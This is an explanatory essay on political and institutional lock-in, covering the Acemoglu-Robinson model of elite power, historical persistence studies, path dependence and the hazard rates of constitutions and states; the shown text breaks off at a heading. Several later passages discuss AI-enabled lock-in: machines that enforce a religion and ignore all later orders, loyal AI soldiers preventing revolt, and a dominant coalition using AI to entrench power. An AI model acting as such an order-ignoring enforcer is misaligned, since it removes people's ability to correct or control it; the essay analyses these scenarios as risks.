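2. Chance determines how strong the citizens are that year, since nobody can predict how well they will organise. In a democracy they also have a fixed advantage.
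3. The stronger side chooses this year's labour institutions and next year's political regime. Landowners choose to hold wages down and have a dictatorship. Citizens choose a competitive labour market and democracy.

Citizens spend nothing because there are too many of them for any one contribution to make a difference. A landowner's contribution does make a difference, although each landowner would prefer the others to pay.

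Suppose there are ten landowners and each unit they spend buys one unit of strength. Under dictatorship each spends 5, so together they win whenever the citizens' strength is 50 or less. Democracy then adds 20 to the citizens' strength. If the landowners kept spending 5 each, they would win only when the citizens' own strength was 30 or less. The model predicts that each will spend 7 instead, for a total of 70, so they win in the same years as before.

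To see why they stop at 7, let x be the greatest strength of the citizens, before any democratic advantage, that the landowners can beat. Let f(x) be the probability density of the citizens' strength at that point, φ the strength that one unit of spending buys, and B what a landowner gains if the group wins. One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by φf(x), so a landowner keeps spending until

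φ × f(x) × B = 1,

where the 1 is the cost of the extra unit. Nothing in this equation except x could depend on the current regime. The prize B is the same in both, because the winner always gets to set this year's wages and next year's regime. The landowners therefore aim for the same x in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democracy gives the citizens an advantage of η and there are M landowners, each has to spend η/(φM) more to reach it. In the example, that is 20/10 = 2.

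A larger advantage for citizens under democracy can even make the landowners win more often. If the landowners lose this year, they face democracy next year, which costs each of them an extra 2. If they value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, avoiding democracy adds 1.8 to what each gains by winning. If the citizens' advantage were raised to 40, avoiding democracy would add 3.6, and the landowners would spend enough to more than offset the larger advantage.

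The exact cancellation depends on two simplifying assumptions, that democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' strength and that the landowners' spending has no diminishing returns. Without them, extra spending still offsets at least some of the citizens' gain. In the abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) write that the offset may be partial or full.

### Four possible outcomes

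Acemoglu and Robinson call their baseline result **invariance**, meaning that the chance that landowners will set the labour rules is the same under democracy and dictatorship. If that chance is 60 percent, the two regimes keep alternating, and so do free and repressive labour markets, so no particular institution locks in. How often each group gets its way stays fixed, which makes invariance closest to power lock-in. Because the model assumes that the same landowners keep the land throughout, it explains how their power could survive a new constitution but does not explain how it could survive land reform.

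**State dependence** means that today's regime affects the chance of having the same regime tomorrow. It arises if democracy also makes the landowners' spending less effective, perhaps by restraining paramilitaries, or if a democracy's labour reforms take time to undo. Suppose landowners win 80 percent of the time in a dictatorship and 30 percent in a democracy. A dictatorship then lasts five years on average and a democracy a little over three. But the effect of the starting regime soon fades. After ten years, a country that began as a dictatorship is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to be a dictatorship than a country that began as a democracy. This is institutional persistence, but it is too weak to count as institutional lock-in under the uncertainty definition.

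In a **captured democracy**, elections survive while the landowners usually dictate the labour rules. Acemoglu and Robinson get this result in a model where the political system is harder to change than economic policy. For example, the landowners might need only to match the citizens' strength to hold down wages, but to exceed it by a certain margin to abolish democracy. In a dictatorship the same margin protects the landowners' regime, so they have less reason to spend heavily on power than in a democracy, where the spending might also bring democracy down. With one further assumption about how the citizens' strength varies, labour repression is more common under democracy. Citizens still defend democracy only because the model gives them some separate benefit from it. If democracy and the landowners' dominance both became very unlikely to end, this would combine institutional lock-in of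 the elections with power lock-in of the landowners.

**Permanent democracy** requires a large enough advantage for the citizens. Suppose their own strength never falls below −30, where a negative number means that the landowners would win the contest in a dictatorship without spending anything. If democracy adds 20, the landowners could still win in some years without spending. If it adds 40, they never could, and the first unit that any landowner spends gives them no chance of winning. There is then an equilibrium in which landowners spend nothing and democracy never ends. This is institutional lock-in in the strict sense, since democracy becomes an absorbing state. But the old equilibrium, in which everyone spends and the regimes alternate, may also exist, and which one occurs can depend on what the landowners expect of one another.

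A modest democratic reform may therefore provoke the landowners into spending more, while a drastic one may persuade them to give up. Acemoglu and Robinson also recommend reforms that reduce what the landowners stand to gain, such as developing industries that compete with them for workers.

### The American South and Colombia

Acemoglu and Robinson use historical cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it. Their main case is the American South, where income per person was about 70 percent of the US average before the Civil War. The war ended slavery, and freed men gained the vote, but the planters kept their land after President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed people 40 acres each. Alabama passed laws against vagrancy and "enticing" workers away from their employers, and the Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep black workers in the cotton fields. The South's income per person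 fell to about half the national average and stayed there until the 1940s.

The planters also won back de jure power. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from black citizens and many poor whites. De facto power thus offset the planters' formal loss and also let them change the formal rules, just as the winners in the model choose next year's regime.

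It is less clear whether the same people remained in the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Jonathan Wiener's research on five Alabama counties, where about 43 percent of elite planter families kept their position through the Civil War, compared with 47 percent in the decade before it. The war evidently made little difference to turnover, but more than half the families lost their position in both periods, which suggests that the planter class was more durable than individual planter families.

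The system broke down after the Second World War. By the end of the 1950s, machines were picking half the cotton in the main cotton states, and black workers had been leaving the South in large numbers since the 1940s. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 then made it much harder for landowners to control politics. In the model's terms, landowners had less to gain from cheap labour, and their de facto power was harder to maintain. Planter dominance lasted roughly a century after slavery ended, but it was always vulnerable to changes in farming technology.

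Colombia is closer to a captured democracy. In 1958 its Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to split the legislature equally and take turns at the presidency for sixteen years. A new party, the Unión Patriótica, won five Senate seats in 1986. Amnesty International reported the murders of more than 500 party members, including a former presidential candidate, and by 1988 the party had been wiped out.

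The paper reports that forty-eight Central American presidents were descendants of a single conquistador, Cristóbal de Alfaro, who arrived in the sixteenth century. This statistic deserves less weight. Someone born thirteen generations later has up to 8,192 ancestors in Alfaro's generation, so in a small country many people who never held office may descend from him too.

### Families that lost their wealth

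*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) has better data on Southern families. It uses census records to compare white households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Slaveholders received no compensation for emancipation, so some of these households lost much more than others. Across the white South, wealth fell by 38 percent at the median and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile between 1860 and 1870.

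The sons of large slaveholders had almost entirely caught up with comparable sons by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940, according to the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021). Inherited skill at running plantations is an unlikely explanation, because the recovery was similar in cities and in counties that did not specialise in cotton. Ager and colleagues found more support for social networks, since the sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less.

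This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which a small, cohesive elite can organise to regain control. But the study measures wealth, schooling and occupation, not political influence. The recovery it finds is also only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, Southern families passed on about a quarter of their losses to their sons and a tenth to their grandsons.

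China's Communists went much further than the Union had. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) digitised county archives to measure landholding before and after the Communist Revolution's land reform. The average county's Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.5 to under 0.1. The Cultural Revolution then closed secondary schools and universities, which excluded the children of the old elite when they reopened. Those children ended up with no more land than people from other families and, if anything, less schooling.

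The researchers linked a modern household survey to the class labels that officials had given people's grandparents. By 2010, the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants earned 16 percent more than other people and had over 11 percent more years of schooling. They also worked longer hours and were more likely to say that effort matters for success. These differences were much larger among people who lived with their parents and absent among those whose parents had died early, which suggests that families passed on attitudes despite land reform.

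The revolution replaced the people who governed China, so this was not power lock-in. The vast majority of the old elite remained outside the new Communist elite, so their grandchildren regained income without regaining office. The families' economic advantage survived the revolution, but it was not especially secure. Alesina and colleagues estimate that a grandchild of the old elite, roughly the top tenth of the population, has a 14.5 percent chance of being in the top tenth today, compared with 10 percent if family background made no difference.

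### Peru's mining districts

*People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that elite families in central China lost influence at first after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, but their descendants regained it under the Qing, while the areas that suffered the most destruction continued to do badly. Evidence about places therefore cannot show on its own that the same people stayed in power.

The best-known study of a place is *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, the mita, covered every community on one side of a boundary and none on the other. Dell compared districts near a stretch of the boundary where both sides had similar terrain and, before 1573, similar populations and tax rates. About two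 centuries after the mita was abolished, household consumption was about 25 percent lower on the mita side, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

In Dell's explanation, the mita's forced labour had a lasting effect because the mita districts had few large landowners, not because an elite kept its power after forced labour formally ended. Spain discouraged large estates there because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Big landowners established themselves mostly on the other side of the boundary, where they had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. In the mita districts, Peru abolished communal landholding soon after the mita ended but did not give peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Dell's result is an example of path dependence, and possibly of a locked-in disadvantage,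 but not of power lock-in, because neither the mita nor a local elite that ran it survived.

### Doubts about the statistics

Many studies of this kind may have found patterns that arise by chance. The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, pointed out that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred districts can contain much less information than a hundred unrelated cases. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, simulated 250 towns scattered across a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but each varied smoothly across the map. A test that ignored location found a significant link between them in 38 percent of simulations, whereas a sound test would find one in about 5 percent.

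They then re-ran one leading regression from each of 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours. Only two remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. For Dell's study, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, rose from 0.001 to 0.19. With only a simple geographical trend added, it was 0.32. The result of a famous study by Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, which traced the quality of modern institutions to the death rates of European colonists, also lost statistical significance.

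Dell's design partly addresses this criticism, because a comparison across a boundary should be less vulnerable to broad trends than a comparison of whole continents, and the two sides looked alike before the mita began. Dell also warned that the household survey was too small to support very flexible models, and drew on the heights of schoolchildren in about four times as many districts. One weak regression does not refute the height evidence. However, Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) checked 25 studies and found that careful research designs generally held up no better than naive ones.

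Conley and Kelly do not claim to disprove any of the studies. An insignificant result may only mean that the data are too noisy to show a real effect, and they think history's influence could still be anything from trivial to overwhelming. Their criticism applies less directly to the studies of slaveholders and Chinese landlords, which compare families instead of places. The case that families can recover from a huge loss of wealth is therefore stronger now than the case that a vanished institution can hold a region back for centuries.

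### Entrenchment by ordinary laws

De facto power often depends on laws that do not mention political power. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, by the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, describes how politicians can use such laws to protect a policy, for example by weakening their opponents. The paper calls this functional entrenchment, as distinct from formal entrenchment, which uses the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional change.

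Southern states used both formal and functional means of lock-in. A poll tax was formal because it changed who could vote. Alabama's law against enticing workers was functional. It kept labourers poor and dependent on the planters, which made the planters harder to oppose, without changing anyone's right to vote. The law came from de jure power but gave the planters a de facto advantage. Someone who checked only the constitution and the election rules for signs of lock-in would have missed that advantage.

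The reverse mistake is to assume that a formally entrenched rule must be applied. Like the Massachusetts speed limit, an entrenched land tax could remain law without being applied if landowners can bribe every tax inspector.

### Control of a technical layer

Software design can also settle a question that the formal rules leave open. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) opens with an example. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new version of the interface that connects extensions to its Chrome browser. Under the old interface, an ad blocker could inspect each request as a web page made it and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the extension must give the browser a list of rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many it can have. Ad blockers could therefore do less, even though Google had not banned them and users kept every legal right to install one.

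Google defended the change on grounds of security and speed, with some justification. The old interface gave malicious extensions the same broad access, and researchers had found that about 90 percent of the blocking rules in the most popular list went unused in typical browsing. Developers also disagree about how much the change reduced blocking ability. But Google is also the largest seller of the kind of advertising that ad blockers remove, and it did not need the agreement of users or the volunteers who maintained the lists to make the change.

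Gamba and colleagues compared ad blockers with spam filters, recommender systems and automated financial advisers. They argue that technical choices in all four areas settled political questions, and that people can get better results while losing the ability to challenge how those results are produced. In their clearest example, spam filtering, inboxes improved substantially while organised opposition to how companies decide what counts as spam collapsed. A survey of user satisfaction would not have detected this loss of power. The test in the previous section is instead whether users could still get their way if they came to want something different.

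Users kept more power where they could switch to an alternative or formally object. Firefox retained the old interface, so the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. Google therefore has a great deal of de facto power over people who stay with Chrome, but it has not locked in what all browsers can block. Financial advisers in the United States answer to a regulator whose rule-making the public can challenge.

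The same study applies this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Many of them connect to outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and the major AI providers adopted it within a year. Anthropic later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a board of platform companies makes the decisions and user organisations have no formal standing. If the standard made it impractical for an agent to compare prices across rival shops, for example, a law guaranteeing everyone the right to use such an agent would achieve little. Gamba and colleagues think the standard is still young enough to change. Changing it will be harder once thousands of companies have built products on it, much as typewriter makers could not easily abandon QWERTY.

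## Hard and soft lock-in

Lock-in is soft when someone could undo it, but the sacrifice or coordination required makes reversal unlikely. For example, companies that have built products on a shared standard could replace it if they paid for the change, but they may be so unlikely to do this that the standard is locked in. Lock-in is hard when no available actor has the means to undo it. An arrangement's reversal cost is whatever it would take to undo it, in resources, coordination or lives.

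### Five obstacles to reversal

The table lists the obstacles from hardest to softest. Its last column distinguishes permanence in principle, where nothing anyone could do would bring about the change, from permanence in practice, where someone could but almost certainly nobody will.

| Obstacle | Example | Hard or soft? | Permanent in principle or in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | A civilisation has used up all the energy within its reach | Hard | In principle |
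| Nobody has the means | Machines that take no orders control every weapon | Hard | In principle, unless someone could acquire the means |
| Prohibitive cost | A country would have to rebuild its whole railway network | Hard if nobody could pay, otherwise soft | In practice, if someone could ever pay |
| Failure to coordinate | Every general wants a new constitution, but none will rebel alone | Soft | In practice |
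| No wish to change | A ruler could abolish the state religion but never will | Neither | In practice |

An arrangement can be harder for some people to reverse than for others, so how hard it is to reverse overall depends on the obstacles facing whoever is best placed to do it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution that dominated the world could keep everyone else from gaining the means to challenge it. It might need only enough surveillance to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle empty parts of space. The people who ran the institution could still change its course, even though its subjects would be powerless to do so.

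Southwood argues in *The feasibility issue* that a change can be feasible even if it requires terrible sacrifices, because people still consider such an option when the alternatives are worse. Some philosophers disagree and think that too great a sacrifice makes a change infeasible. But a country might accept a war that kills a tenth of its people if it expects its present rulers to kill half of them. Soft lock-in can therefore end because the existing arrangement gets worse, even if reversing it would take no less sacrifice than before.

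Some coordination failures are harder to fix than others. The generals need only a signal, because each will gladly join a rebellion that the others are joining. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) analyses a harder case, in which each person sensibly saves time by relying on AI, but together they lower their shared standards of knowledge. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Even if everyone else checked what AI systems told them, each person would still save time by not checking. A signal would therefore not be enough, although Hila argues that better communication and institutional norms could help.

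The distinction between hard and soft lock-in is different from the distinction between lock-in that is permanent in principle and lock-in that is permanent only in practice. Suppose a small country cannot free itself from an empire today, whatever it sacrifices, but could win if it spent a century building up its industry. The empire's rule is hard lock-in to the extent that nobody can end it now. But it is permanent only in practice, because the country could eventually end it, however unlikely it is to keep building for a hundred years.

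The ruler who will not abolish the religion is a different kind of exception. One order would be enough, so neither cost nor coordination stands in the way, and the lock-in is neither hard nor soft. It is clearer to treat the ruler's unwillingness as a separate obstacle than to count it as a cost, as an economist might. If it were a cost that no reward could ever outweigh, the lock-in would be hard, even though the ruler could end it at any time. Unwillingness comes last in the table because so little would be needed to overcome it, but it may outlast the other obstacles. An immortal ruler's devotion might never weaken, even after a poor country has grown rich enough to afford new railways.

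### The price of changing a standard

A model in Arthur's 1983 paper shows how quickly a choice of standard can become harder to reverse. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between two standards, A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each adopter of a standard adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later.

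At first, people choose the standard they naturally prefer, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once A leads by more than 20, its popularity is worth more than 2 to the next person, which outweighs even a natural preference for B. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B is equally likely to win in the same way, and on average it takes 441 adopters before one standard is 21 ahead.

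Now suppose a government wants to switch to B when A already leads by 120. That lead is worth 12, so the subsidy that would make a new adopter indifferent is

- 12 − 2 = 10 for someone who naturally prefers B
- 12 + 2 = 14 for someone who naturally prefers A.

A subsidy of 9 would change nobody's choice. A subsidy of 12 would sway only the people who naturally prefer B, so the lead would fluctuate again and either standard might win. The government would have to offer slightly more than 14 to be sure of reversing the trend.

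The government can reduce the subsidy over time, because each person who chooses B cuts A's lead by one and so lowers the necessary subsidy by 0.1. It must continue until B is 21 ahead, which takes 141 adopters. The subsidy falls steadily from 14 to nothing, so it averages 7 and totals about 987. The total would have been about 86 if the government had acted when A was only 21 ahead, and would be over 74,000 if it waited until A was 1,200 ahead. The cost rises roughly with the square of the lead, because a larger lead requires more subsidies and larger ones. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to support it at the start.

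Whether this lock-in is hard or soft depends on how much anyone can spend to overcome it. With a lead of 120, it is soft if some government has 1,000 to spend and hard if nobody can raise more than 100.

Arthur also noted that two standards can share a market if the benefits of popularity stop growing. If earlier adopters could never add more than 1.5 to a standard's value, for example, no lead would outweigh a natural preference worth 2, and neither standard would lock in. A religion might resemble this case if belonging to the majority brings little further advantage once every town has a temple.

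### Was something better within reach?

An arrangement that is expensive to reverse need not be a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** early events determine the outcome but do no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and be no worse off.
- **Second-degree:** people come to regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better when they made the choice.
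- **Third-degree:** a better alternative was both known and attainable, then or later, but people did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error "remediable".

They illustrate the differences with two home video recorder formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree path dependence. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways early buyers could not foresee, the path dependence was second-degree. It was third-degree if most buyers preferred Beta all along but bought VHS because they did not know others agreed.

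Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the market did not make a mistake in choosing VHS over Beta. Beta had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but this head start did not lock it in. VHS tapes could record for longer, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Beta in the United States by more than two to one.

They expect third-degree cases to be rare because people who would gain from a change have a reason to pay for it. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to the first customers and recover the loss from later ones. Arthur's model leaves this out because nobody in it owns either technology. Its users also cannot wait to see which technology wins, and the choices of later adopters do not affect them.

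Liebowitz and Margolis's test is for avoidable waste, which is not the same as lock-in. They count the trouble of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching, so if a switch would cost 987 and bring benefits of 900, they would say there is nothing to remedy. The old standard could still be locked in, and people might reasonably wish that an earlier generation had chosen differently.

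The argument that the winners will pay for change is also much weaker in politics. A dictator's subjects may value their freedom far more than the dictator values power, and they could offer the dictator a generous pension to give up power. But nothing would force them to keep paying once the dictator had given up the army, so the dictator has good reason to refuse. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that people may deliberately make political bargains hard to alter, to bind the parties. In a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

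The test is hard to apply to values, because people who disagree about morality also disagree about which alternative is better. Suppose people in the 1960s had been able to lock their descendants into the same prejudices. Someone who thinks nobody could have known better at the time would call this second-degree path dependence. But many of those prejudices already had well-known critics, so it looks more like a remediable error.

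### An experiment with platforms

In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published an experiment on whether people get stuck with an inferior product. Eighty participants played in groups of four, according to Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). In each round of 15 periods, one platform, usually the inferior one, had a monopoly for the first five. A competitor then appeared, and participants could choose between the two. The groups played sixty such rounds and never got stuck on the inferior platform, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Even when the better platform arrived second and cost more to join, it had 90 percent of the market after four periods.

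In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got nearly the same result. Each group resembled a market with two buyers and two sellers, who earned more when they met more people of the other type and fewer competitors. In one version, after the joining fee, each person earned 9 points a period if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one.

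Heggedal and Helland then changed one payoff. Someone who met both people of the other type on the worse platform, with no competitor there, now earned 19 points instead of 8. The change should not have affected perfectly rational players, because the best choice in every situation stayed the same. But the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent for the last ten periods. An initial monopoly for the worse platform also made people about ten percentage points less likely to choose the better one.

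Even so, the students did not lock in to the worse platform. In the final round, 27 percent of them changed their choice from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Together, the two experiments suggest that a head start seldom traps people who can switch easily, but that such people may not settle on the best option.

This is weak evidence about regimes. The participants could switch in every period for a small fee, and nobody punished them for it, whereas a general who changes sides too early may be executed. Regimes can also prevent people from learning how many others want a change, which the participants could find out within a few minutes by playing.

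The result is even less relevant to values. All the participants wanted more points and could see from the same table which platform offered more. But people who judge a rival moral code by their own values will usually think it worse, so they have no reason to switch to it together. The experiment tested whether people who want to change and have the means to can do so together, but it did not test the other four obstacles.

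The economics blog Marginal Revolution said that the QWERTY theory "probably should be laid to rest" for ordinary products, but that it could explain why people are stuck with an inefficient language, since switching languages is truly difficult. Moral codes and legal systems are probably more like languages than platforms in this respect, because they take years to learn and are of little use to someone who adopts them alone.

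### Could but will not

Australia almost certainly will not invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific state, but it easily could. Southwood uses this example to show that a very unlikely action may still be feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a well-known analysis in which someone is able to do something if they would do it when they tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines a related view, in which an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. A glass can be disposed to break when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the ruler is disposed to succeed in abolishing the religion if they try, but is not disposed to try.

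The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, with no racket or ball, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do so now. Similarly, subjects whom a regime has disarmed know how to rebel but lack the weapons to do it. The ruler has both the general and the specific ability to act but chooses not to.

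It is harder to say what a society can do if someone has designed its members to dislike a change. Southwood discusses an imaginary case in which the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish, and someone is drowning in water that contains harmless ones. Phelps would save the person if he tried, but his phobia makes him incapable of trying. The analysis above implies that he is able to save the person. This seems wrong to many people, although some philosophers accept it.

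Suppose a government creates citizens who are revolted by the idea of an election. They know how to print ballots and count votes, and they would succeed in holding an election if they tried. Philosophers have not settled whether being able to do something requires being able to try, so it is unclear whether these citizens are able to hold one. For lock-in, it is more useful to ask what would get them to try. If ten years of terrible government would be enough, their revulsion is only a strong preference. But if nothing that could happen to them would change their minds, they are no more likely to hold an election than people who lack the means.

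The citizens' situation is also more stable than Phelps's because they may approve of their revulsion and refuse a cure, whereas he may hate his phobia and would probably accept one. If they do approve of their revulsion, nobody in their society is trying to get rid of it, although whoever designs the next generation could still leave it out.

People who are unwilling to do something can also make themselves unable to do it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, and has them tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The political theorist Jon Elster's 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* uses the story to explain how people bind themselves. Ulysses expects that the song will make him want to go to the Sirens, so he makes himself unable to. The crew can still steer the ship, but they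 never want to steer towards the song because they can't hear it.

A ruler who fears losing their faith could keep every opposing argument out of the palace, as the wax keeps out the song, but would still be able to abolish the religion. Or they could bind themselves, as Ulysses does, by handing the army to machines that will enforce the religion and ignore all later orders, including the ruler's own. This would bind other people too, which Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* emphasised as a common purpose of constitutions. If nobody could ever regain control of the machines, the lock-in would be hard. But Ulysses stays at the mast only because his crew refuse to untie him, and if one engineer can still reprogram the machines, the religion's survival likewise depends on what that engineer wants.

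## How long lock-in lasts

Suppose machines enforce a religion and engineers can still reprogram them. The religion will last until some engineer does so. If the chance of this is one in 500 each year, that is the religion's hazard rate, the chance per year that an arrangement ends, given that it has lasted until then.

If the hazard rate h never changes, the chance of surviving for t years is

exp(−ht),

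where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To derive this, divide each year into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 − h/n, and the chance of getting through all nt of them is (1 − h/n)^(nt), which approaches exp(−ht) as n grows. After a thousand years, ht is 2 for the religion, so it has about a 14 percent chance of still being in force. Its average lifetime is 1/h, or 500 years.

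A 90 percent chance of lasting a million years requires exp(−1,000,000h) to equal 0.9. Taking natural logarithms gives

h = −ln(0.9)/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000000105,

or about one in ten million per year. An arrangement with that hazard rate would last 9.5 million years on average. To be fairly sure of reaching a date, it needs an average lifetime much longer than the time until then.

### Constitutions and states

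Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, compiled a record of 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789 and found a mean lifespan of 17 years. They estimate that half of constitutions are gone by age 18 and that only 19 percent are left at 50. If the risk were constant, losing half by age 18 would mean a hazard rate of 3.9 percent a year. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need a rate about 365,000 times lower.

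A constitution's risk of ending changes with its age. About 7 percent end within two years. The risk peaks at around ages 10 and 35, and seems to fall only as constitutions approach 50. Few last much longer than that. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the others had been adopted less than 100 years before the count.

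The average hazard rate of constitutions can fall with age even if no individual constitution becomes safer. If half of all new constitutions have a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year and the other half have a constant rate of 1 percent, the average starts at 5.5 percent. After fifty years, nearly all the fragile constitutions have ended, and the average among the survivors is 1.1 percent.

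Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. Their model gives an easily amended constitution a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. At that rate, even the easily amended constitution would have about a one in 1,250 chance of lasting a thousand years. A constitution that survives through constant amendment may also preserve few of its original rules.

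A constitution and a regime can have very different lifespans. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, but its government remained authoritarian throughout by the measure Elkins and colleagues used. Colombia changed regime several times under one constitution. A hazard rate therefore applies only to a particular feature of society, such as its constitution or its regime.

For premodern states, by contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. They studied 324 states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Fragile states tend to end early, which should lower the average risk among those that survive, so the rise suggests that many states became weaker as they aged.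 Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes such as environmental damage and growing inequality.

When the hazard changes with age, the survival formula uses the sum of the yearly hazards in place of ht. For example, if a state's hazard rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 percent over two centuries, the sum is 200 × 0.5 percent, or 1, and the state has a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. If the hazard then stays at 0.8 percent, the next two centuries add 1.6 to the sum, and the chance of reaching 400 years is 7 percent. A hazard that levels off allows a few states to persist for millennia, but lock-in would require the hazard to keep falling.

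### Adding up the causes

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have failed to last. The yearly risks in this table are invented.

| Cause | Yearly risk | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 1% | Spanish conquerors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, or territory that nobody can conquer |
| Ageing and succession | 0.5% | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union | Rulers or AI systems that do not age |
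| New technology | 0.5% | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when people have made every major invention |
| Internal revolt | 2% | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |

If the causes are independent, their annual hazards add up. The total is 4 percent, so the government lasts 25 years on average. Ending ageing would cut the total to 3.5 percent and raise the average to 29 years. Preventing every revolt would raise it to 50 years. Removing any three of the four causes would raise it to at most 200 years. To last a million years, the government would have to make all four extremely unlikely.

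Anders Sandberg estimates that dictators would rule about four years longer without ageing. He explains in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that the figure comes from a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method for estimating how a factor such as age changes the chance of losing power. Dictators in the data rule for about 12 years on average. If their chance of losing power each year were constant, an increase from 12 years to 16 would mean that ageing accounts for a quarter of that chance. Most of the danger to dictators comes from the people around them. The same was true in ancient Rome, where 43 of 69 emperors died violently, according to *Power laws in the Roman Empire*.

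The few rulers with an exceptionally low hazard, or yearly risk of losing power, matter more for lock-in than the average ruler. Wiblin and Harris report that Bryan Caplan gave an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a hazard of about 0.3 percent a year until 2018. With a constant hazard and an average reign of 16 years, the chance would be under 2 percent. But Sandberg notes that a dictator's risk starts high and falls as he gets rid of competitors, and Stalin had been doing that for decades.

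Ending ageing would probably prolong regimes even less than it would prolong individual rule. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) found in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to a change of regime. A dictator who stays in office until death has usually kept the loyalty of insiders, and they have good reason to agree on a successor who will protect their privileges. However, the successor may hold different values from the dictator's.

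The causes may also affect one another. A general who expects to succeed an ailing dictator may be willing to wait, but has more reason to plan a coup if the dictator will never age. Ending ageing could then increase the risk of revolt and add less than four years.

Removing the threat of invasion may also expose a state to internal collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model in which 30 percent of states collapse from internal crises, which come when the elite has outgrown the positions available to it. Neighbours annex the other 70 percent. The largest empires in the model have few rivals able to invade them, but they do not last correspondingly long because they all collapse internally. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but that alone would not make it permanent.

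Holden Karnofsky adds two sources of instability: natural events and "chaos", meaning a government's limited ability to control what happens in its territory. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of instability, but that competition between societies is harder to remove because advanced societies could still attack one another. New technology may stop threatening lock-in before technological maturity. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an invention can overturn the existing order only if the competing groups are fairly evenly matched. If one coalition already dominates and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, it is implausible that an invention would let a powerless group overtake it.

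### Lock-in escape velocity

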